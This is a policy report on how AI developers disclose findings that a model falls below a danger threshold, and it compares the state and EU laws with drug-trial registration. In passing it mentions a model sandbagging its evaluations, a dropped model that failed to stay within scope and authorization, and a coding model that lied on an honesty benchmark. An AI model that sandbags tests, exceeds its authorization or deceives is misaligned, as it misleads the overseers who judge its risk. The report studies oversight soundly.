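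OpenAI kept its older ratings after The Midas Project's complaint. In mid-November, its system card for GPT-6.2 still used High and Critical.

### Astra's cybersecurity rating

OpenAI was much more open about Astra's cybersecurity rating. It had rated every earlier model below Critical for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such systems from only a high-level goal.

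The interim finding had immediate effects because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for risky actions, including during training and testing, and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model's capabilities. Later that month, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

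On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. By then the company had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of some web browsers that runs JavaScript. Astra did well again, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

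Outsiders can check parts of this without trusting OpenAI, because the software's maintainers can confirm that the two flaws are real. Outsiders could not check a finding that Astra was below Critical in the same way, because a failed attack proves much less than a working one.

The August announcement probably did not cause all the delays that followed. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28 while it set stricter safety and security requirements. The effects of the interim finding are hard to separate from those of the incident, and OpenAI might have taken the same precautions if it had kept the finding private. But the announcement let outsiders compare the company's behavior with its framework while the company was still preparing the release. OpenAI still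 released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after publishing its doubt.

This is only one case, and a fairly easy one for the company to disclose. A developer can gain customers by announcing that its model is extremely good at finding security flaws, but it would gain fewer by announcing that it could not rule out help with biological weapons. OpenAI has also disclosed a decision that was probably less welcome to its customers, though it was about the model's behavior rather than a capability threshold. In late September, it dropped a newer version of Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026).

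### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on November 9. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same underlying model for organizations that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Fable's safeguards were already in place, so the public version was still protected after this determination.

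The evidence came largely from an exercise in which people used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Experts then graded their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- No report scored higher than three out of ten for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model. Their estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.
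- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was.

The time saved was nearly double that with Opus 5.5, which suggests that the model is a powerful assistant. But low feasibility scores and poor judgment suggest that it can't yet replace a leading specialist, which it would have to do to meet the threshold. The participants' own estimates deserve less weight than the feasibility scores, because people can easily misjudge what they would have managed without help.

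Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold, but asks what higher number would have put it above. Anthropic's policy leaves this to judgment, so readers can see that the model improved but not how close it came to the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance, because each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last until someone works out how to get around the remaining weaknesses.

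Anthropic itself had been less sure about the CB-2 threshold since Mythos 5. It called its conclusion that Mythos 5 was below the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". These disclosures are useful because a bare verdict would have hidden the company's doubts. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes reporting such doubts more formally, through warning levels between the two thresholds that track how far a model has removed particular bottlenecks.

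*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but raised three concerns. Much of the case depended on subjective ratings that may have come from fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test, on modeling and designing RNA sequences, may have understated the model's ability, because the review estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times more resources. The greatest concern was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy.

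The reviewers suggested that a third party could read all the nonpublic data, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. This would suit decisions about biological weapons well, because Anthropic can't safely publish everything a reader would need to check them.

Mowshowitz disagreed with another negative determination for Mythos 5.2, on automated AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, so the main estimate is close to the threshold and the upper end is well above it. Part of the disagreement may come from Anthropic's July rewording of the threshold, which excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down.

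### Determinations that rest on another model

Companies sometimes justify a negative determination mainly by comparing the model with another. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in research ability, and added that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and had not accelerated progress enough to cross the threshold.

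Such comparisons save effort, and outsiders can easily check them if the company publishes both sets of scores. But they rely on the verdict on the comparison model being correct. In November, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July, including Mythos 5, had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If so, scoring lower than Mythos 5 doesn't by itself show that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold. A company that corrects one determination should therefore recheck any others that depended on it, and readers can only ask for this if the original reports name the model used for comparison.

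### Missing reports and thresholds that "didn't apply"

Google and xAI have faced complaints about decisions for which they published little or no evidence. These accounts come from Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's investigations, so they reflect a critic's view.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini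 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model.

Google's two answers describe different kinds of decision. The first describes an exclusion decision, since it means Deep Think needed no new assessment. The second implies that Google tested the model and reached a negative determination without publishing the evidence. A higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is better at making weapons, so Google may well have been right about the danger. But the score more than doubled, which looks like a material increase in performance, and outsiders had no results to check Google's conclusion against.

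xAI's case concerned honesty and not a dangerous ability, but the company used similar reasoning to avoid a threshold. In August 2025, it published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. At least xAI gave a reason that people could argue with. A company that made the same exception without publishing the score would have left outsiders with nothing to question.

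In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. More importantly for its negative determinations, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that models were as far below the threshold as the policy required. Anthropic judged that the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. It had recorded the elicitation problems in an internal report, so the public learned of them only because the company later chose to review its compliance and publish the findings.

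### How often system cards report thresholds not reached

These cases can't show how common good or bad reporting is, because the best-known ones attracted a complaint or came with unusually detailed evidence. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents system cards as trading cards, is a start toward a wider comparison. It lets readers compare safety evidence and look for gaps in the reporting for 28 models from nine developers, though OpenAI and Anthropic made 16 of them. But its index doesn't include the number of thresholds each developer reported as not reached, or how much evidence was given for each determination.

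No such count seems to exist yet. Making one would require checking, for every model, whether the company reported a decision on each of its thresholds, because counting only the verdicts in system cards would miss the thresholds on which a company said nothing. The count would also have to include models released without their own card, such as the Deep Think update. For Astra, this method would show that OpenAI disclosed no decision on loss of control, but not whether it had made one.

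## What the law requires developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. The summary will usually include a decision that the model falls below a danger threshold, but none of these laws requires the developer to publish the evidence for that decision. European Union rules require developers to disclose much more to the regulator, but perhaps less to the public. The EU also has a rule for companies that exempt themselves from a stricter category, but it covers products such as hiring software, not frontier models.

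### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it defines its capability thresholds and checks models against them. The company chooses the thresholds, the tests and the standard of proof, and the law sets no minimum level of strictness. The company must then follow its framework, which makes its safety policy enforceable. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex rested on this duty.

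When the developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report.

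Model M's developer might satisfy this with two sentences, one saying that it assessed Model M under its framework and found it below the biological-weapons threshold, and one saying that no outside evaluators took part. A better summary would give the score of 52% and the 60% line, but the statute requires only "summaries" and doesn't define the word. If the developer redacts anything from a published document, it must keep the redacted material for five years. SB 53 doesn't similarly require it to keep the test logs or the memo in which staff explained their decision.

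Exclusion decisions are even easier to leave out, because the summary covers only assessments the developer has conducted, not those its framework lets it skip. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think update would depend heavily on Google's own definition of such a change.

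The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap because it doesn't list automated AI research. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A company could argue that a decision like Anthropic's, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold, is not an assessment of catastrophic risk and needn't appear in the report. This argument isn't strong, since people worry about automated research partly because it could lead to a loss of control, but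 the text doesn't rule it out.

SB 53 does not require a company to report publicly on models it uses only internally. Instead, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A company could therefore tell the state that it has determined an internal model is below a threshold without the public learning of it.

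A developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

#### When a determination turns out to be false

A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

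This exception matters for negative determinations. Suppose Model M later turns out to have been above the threshold. If competent testers missed this because the model sandbagged, the developer's statement was false but probably lawful. If a manager had told the testers not to use a better prompt, the developer could hardly claim good faith. If the developer was honest but careless, the outcome is less certain, because the state could argue that no reasonable company would have relied on such a weak test.

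Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too.

Whistleblower protection may be a stronger deterrent. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, a group that should include many of the people who test models. These covered employees can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. Proof that a developer deliberately ran weak tests would probably have to come from one of them.

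#### Carnegie's recommendations

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how California should put SB 53 into practice. They describe an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. They want California to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

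Verification is the weaker part of the arrangement when a developer decides that its model falls below a danger threshold. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries but has no power of its own to demand the tests behind them. Singer and colleagues also treat the level of detail in company frameworks as something California still has to decide. That decision could matter as much as any new reporting duty, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

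### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the frameworks and transparency reports the law requires as identical to California's. The wording of the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs slightly. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. That might give New York slightly better grounds to object to a vague framework.

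The more important difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive the confidential summaries about internal use and publish a list of large frontier developers. The list will name only companies, so it won't show which models they have assessed or against which thresholds. But the office can also make rules, and the act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. New York could probably use this power to require developers to file their negative determinations, without needing another statute. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

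The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same penalties but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the premises, and may restrict note-taking.

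An auditor could therefore read Model M's full test results and check whether the developer ran every test that its framework required. But the audit assesses compliance, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass with a poorly supported determination. The section under audit also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might still have grounds to report a violation if the evidence plainly didn't support the words "below the threshold".

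Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the audit. Illinois also requires risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable. If companies give a result for each threshold, counting the thresholds that models did not reach would be much easier for researchers than it is with today's system cards.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that companies must identify themselves to the state from January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not start until January 2028.

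All three states use the limit of 10^26 operations, and the main duties don't cover a model trained with less computation, however dangerous it is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that computation is a convenient screen, since a company can measure it and knows the figure before training. But companies can plan a training run to stay under the limit, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and a little extra training can add important abilities. A developer can therefore avoid having to make a negative determination if its model is efficient enough. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition.

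### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

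The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If training Model M had taken 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would not meet the American definition of a frontier model, but its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks.

Under Article 52, the developer can use that notification to argue that Model M is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The developer must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the strict rules apply. None of the three state laws gives an authority a comparable power to reject a developer's claim that its model is safe enough to escape extra duties. The public learns less than the Commission does, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but doesn't have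 to list the models it has excused or publish the arguments that convinced it.

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety and security chapter. A signatory sets risk tiers in advance and decides before release whether each risk from the model is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report explaining the decision. The report covers the evaluations and their results, the reasons the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

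A developer that follows the Code therefore has to write down, justify and file a negative determination. Loss of control is one of the risks that every signatory has to assess, so the AI Office may hold a confidential report with the loss-of-control rating for GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI hasn't published.

The Code sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Suppose Model M has been through the whole process and the AI Office has its report. Its successor, Model N, can qualify if it scores no higher than Model M on the relevant light benchmarks and the developer knows of no other difference that would add to the risk. The developer then doesn't need independent evaluators for Model N, but it must explain in its report why it didn't use them. Most company frameworks provide for less documentation of exclusion decisions.

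The public may see little of this. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They can also remove sensitive commercial information, or details that would weaken their safeguards. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act's rules for these models or giving misleading information in response to a request from the Commission. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

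### Registering a system judged not high-risk

Another part of the AI Act contains the closest existing rule to a duty to disclose negative determinations. The act treats certain listed uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk and imposes extra duties on systems for those uses. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, can decide that its system isn't high-risk even if its use is listed.

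According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system qualifies for this exemption only if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task, preparation for a later assessment, or polishing work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people can't qualify. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption is narrow, and a provider can't claim it for harmless parts of an AI agent if the whole agent doesn't meet the conditions.

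A company whose software only converts job applications into a standard layout might use the exemption. Nobody has to approve its decision, but under Article 6(4) the company must document its assessment before the software goes on sale and give that documentation to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) also requires the company to register itself and the software in an EU database.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed keeping the documentation requirement but abolishing the registration requirement. The argument for abolishing registration is that it costs money and, if the provider's assessment is correct, the system poses no significant risk. Authorities would still have been able to request the assessment.

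Opponents answered that few people would know what to ask for. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* argued that the public would be unable to find out which companies had exempted themselves, and that people affected by a system would lack the information to challenge its exemption. It also warned that careless providers could undercut responsible ones. A joint letter against the deletion had 60 signatories, including independent public authorities, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies also objected, citing accountability and public trust.

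The opponents had the better argument. An authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists and suspects the provider has exempted it. Without a register, the authority would have to rely on complaints, press reports or its own searches. A provider that has already written its assessment can also fill in a short form with little extra work.

The EU's lawmakers mostly agreed. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the registration and calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but requires providers to enter less information. In April, as EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) pointed out, both Parliament and the member states wanted to drop the reason for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on sale. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticizes the final deal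 because having less information makes it harder for outsiders to check whether providers have classified their systems correctly.

Dropping the reason from the entry would matter more than dropping the countries. A journalist or an official can use an entry without the reason to find out whom to question, which is useful, but with the reason, a reader could spot a bad exemption without having to ask. An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

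Such a register has no track record yet. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. The rule would also be harder to apply to frontier models. An outsider can often tell from a product description whether software only rearranges job applications, but no description of Model M would reveal whether it can help someone build a weapon. A short entry would show that the developer had made a decision, but a reader would need the test results to judge it.

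### The federal government

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directs a group led by the National Security Agency to create a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing. According to De Mooy, the benchmarking will be classified, the agency's director decides which models the framework covers, and the White House said it would keep the framework secret.

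When the government decides that a model isn't dangerous enough to cover, it is therefore making a negative determination of its own, which it has no duty to publish. Even the developer may be unable to predict the decision or find out why its model was or wasn't covered. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models, which removed another source of independent evidence.

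Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of test tasks could help both attackers and companies that want to prepare a model for the test. De Mooy accepts that, but points out that US export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. She wants the government to state in unclassified form what kinds of capability trigger a review and what standard of evidence applies, and to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and the outcomes. She notes that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say their models have completed the review. Without published criteria, customers couldn't tell what such a statement meant.

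Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as an attempt to add transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other bills, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer's own finding that its model was safe would no longer be enough to release it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see how staff reach such findings. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

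### Duties by law

The table shows what each set of rules requires when a developer decides that a model or system is below a threshold. In the last row, the government makes that decision.

| Rules | Must someone decide? | Written record | Sent to an authority | Published | If the decision is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the company's framework requires it | No separate duty | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summary of results at release | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
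| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | No separate duty | As in California; the new office can add duties | As in California | Same exception; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (framework and audits from 2028) | As in California | No separate duty, but an auditor can examine the evidence | Internal-use summaries and the redacted audit report | Machine-readable summary of results, and the redacted audit report | Same exception; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
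| EU, models with systemic risk | Yes, for developers that follow the Code | Yes, in the model report | Yes, to the AI Office | Summary where necessary; none for similarly safe models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the act's rules |
| EU, listed systems judged not high-risk | Yes, to use the exemption | Yes, before release | On request | Short entry in the EU database | Fine for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules |
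| White House process | The government decides which models to cover | Classified | The government already holds it | No duty | No stated penalty |

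## What drug trials show about registering studies and reporting results

The EU's register of AI systems that providers have judged not high-risk has no track record yet, but registers of drug trials have a long one. Since the 2000s, medical journals and governments have required drug companies to register trials in advance, and governments have also required them to report the results. Both rules aim to counter publication bias, which arises when studies with welcome results are published and others are not.

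### What 74 antidepressant trials showed

Publication bias is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, avoided this problem by using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register with the agency the trials it will rely on and specify in advance how it will collect and analyze the data. It must then report the results using those methods, so the agency's files include trials that failed.

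Turner and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients and searched the journals for each one. The agency counted a trial as positive if the drug beat a placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure the company had named beforehand. The "questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative. Typically, the drug had failed on the primary outcome but done well on several lesser ones.

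| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so the published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set of trials did. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but the bias exaggerated how well.

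The 11 trials in the fourth column are the hardest for a reader to spot. In each, the drug failed on the primary outcome, and the article presented a different, favorable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the original outcome. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them.

### The rules that followed

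The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that registrations rose by 73% within five months that year. Because the editors could enforce the rule only by refusing articles, they couldn't make a company register a trial it didn't want to publish.

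In the US, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors (the companies or institutions in charge) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final visit for the primary outcome. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a regulation known as the Final Rule settled the question in January 2017. The FDA can now fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. Results from the first trials under the rule were due in January 2018.

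The EU requires sponsors of drug trials conducted in Europe since 2004 to post results within 12 months of completion. Its 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation repeats the one-year limit and exposes sponsors to fines.

Registration and reporting solve different problems. Outsiders can learn from a registration that a trial exists and what its main outcome is supposed to be, but the sponsor may never report the results. If the sponsor reports results without having registered the trial, outsiders can't tell whether it ran other trials or changed the main outcome along the way. Similarly, if Model M's developer had only registered its 200 questions and the 60% line, the public would know that a test was due and could ask about it. If the developer had only reported the score of 52%, the public wouldn't know how many other tests it had run before that one.

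### How many sponsors comply

The most thorough count comes from DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). They downloaded the entire register and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and, including late reports, for 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time rate had not improved since the middle of 2018. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. US government trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

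The latest official figure is slightly better. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. It had found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law (FDA, 2026), so about 70% had reported something, compared with 63.8% in 2019. But the two counts used different methods, and according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026), the FDA didn't disclose what period it had examined. Late reporting also remains common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 appeared, on average, after the one-year legal deadline.

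The gap between companies and public bodies is wider in France. Sponsors there posted results within three years for 69% of private trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who work in the field, think this is true of a limited number of cases. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, they write that, in their experience, results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. The figures fit their account fairly well, since universities and government agencies have less money at stake than companies and report less. The figures don't rule out suppression by companies,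 though, since DeVito and colleagues found that once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

The FDA has rarely gone beyond warnings. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. As of July 2026, the FDA's public list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fine against any of the eight. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022.

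Even so, the few formal notices seem to have worked. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, described the first five as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply, although no fine followed. Sponsors also tend to complete studies and publish the results when the FDA is expecting a particular study and can notice if it doesn't arrive. RAPS's *Study* describes a 2026 analysis of studies that the FDA required, or that companies promised, when the agency approved a drug. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine drugs in ten and published the great majority of those results.

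### Whether registration changed the results

In their 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and the companies published all 15. Journal articles reported seven of the other trials as not positive. Six were never published, including five trials of one drug, vilazodone. The last two appeared only in a pooled article, which accounted for dropouts with a different method and reached a positive conclusion.

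The share of unfavorable trials published honestly had therefore risen from 11% to 47%. The follow-up bases the 11% on four trials of 37, while the original study counted three of 36. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and there was no bias for the two newest drugs. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. The follow-up's 30 trials of four drugs are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

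In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After that, only two of 25 did. Advance registration was strongly associated with the drop, as one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. But ordinary care for heart disease had also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations.

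The evidence that registration exposes switched outcomes is more direct. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared the primary outcomes registered for 147 properly registered trials with those in their published articles. The outcomes differed in 46 trials. The researchers could tell which results the change favored in 23 of these, and in 19 it favored statistically significant ones.

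Journals didn't always correct misreported outcomes when they were pointed out. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks. They found discrepancies between the planned and reported outcomes in 58 and wrote to the journal each time. The journals published 23 of the letters. All five had endorsed standards that forbid undeclared changes of outcome, but a public record of the original plan was not enough to make the editors enforce them.

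### Which results a company wants to hide

An AI developer that tests for a dangerous ability hopes to find nothing, whereas most drug companies hope to find an effect. An antidepressant trial that finds no effect is a commercial disappointment and may go unpublished. Model M's developer will gladly publish a score of 52%, but it might prefer not to publish a 71%, or a 61% that one tester got with an unusual prompt.

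| Study | Result the company hopes for | Result at risk of suppression | Error in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of whether a drug works | An effect | No effect | The drug looks too effective |
| Study of a drug's side effects | No harm | Harm, or an unclear sign of it | The drug looks too safe |
| Test of an AI model for a dangerous ability | No ability | A high or borderline score | The model looks too safe |

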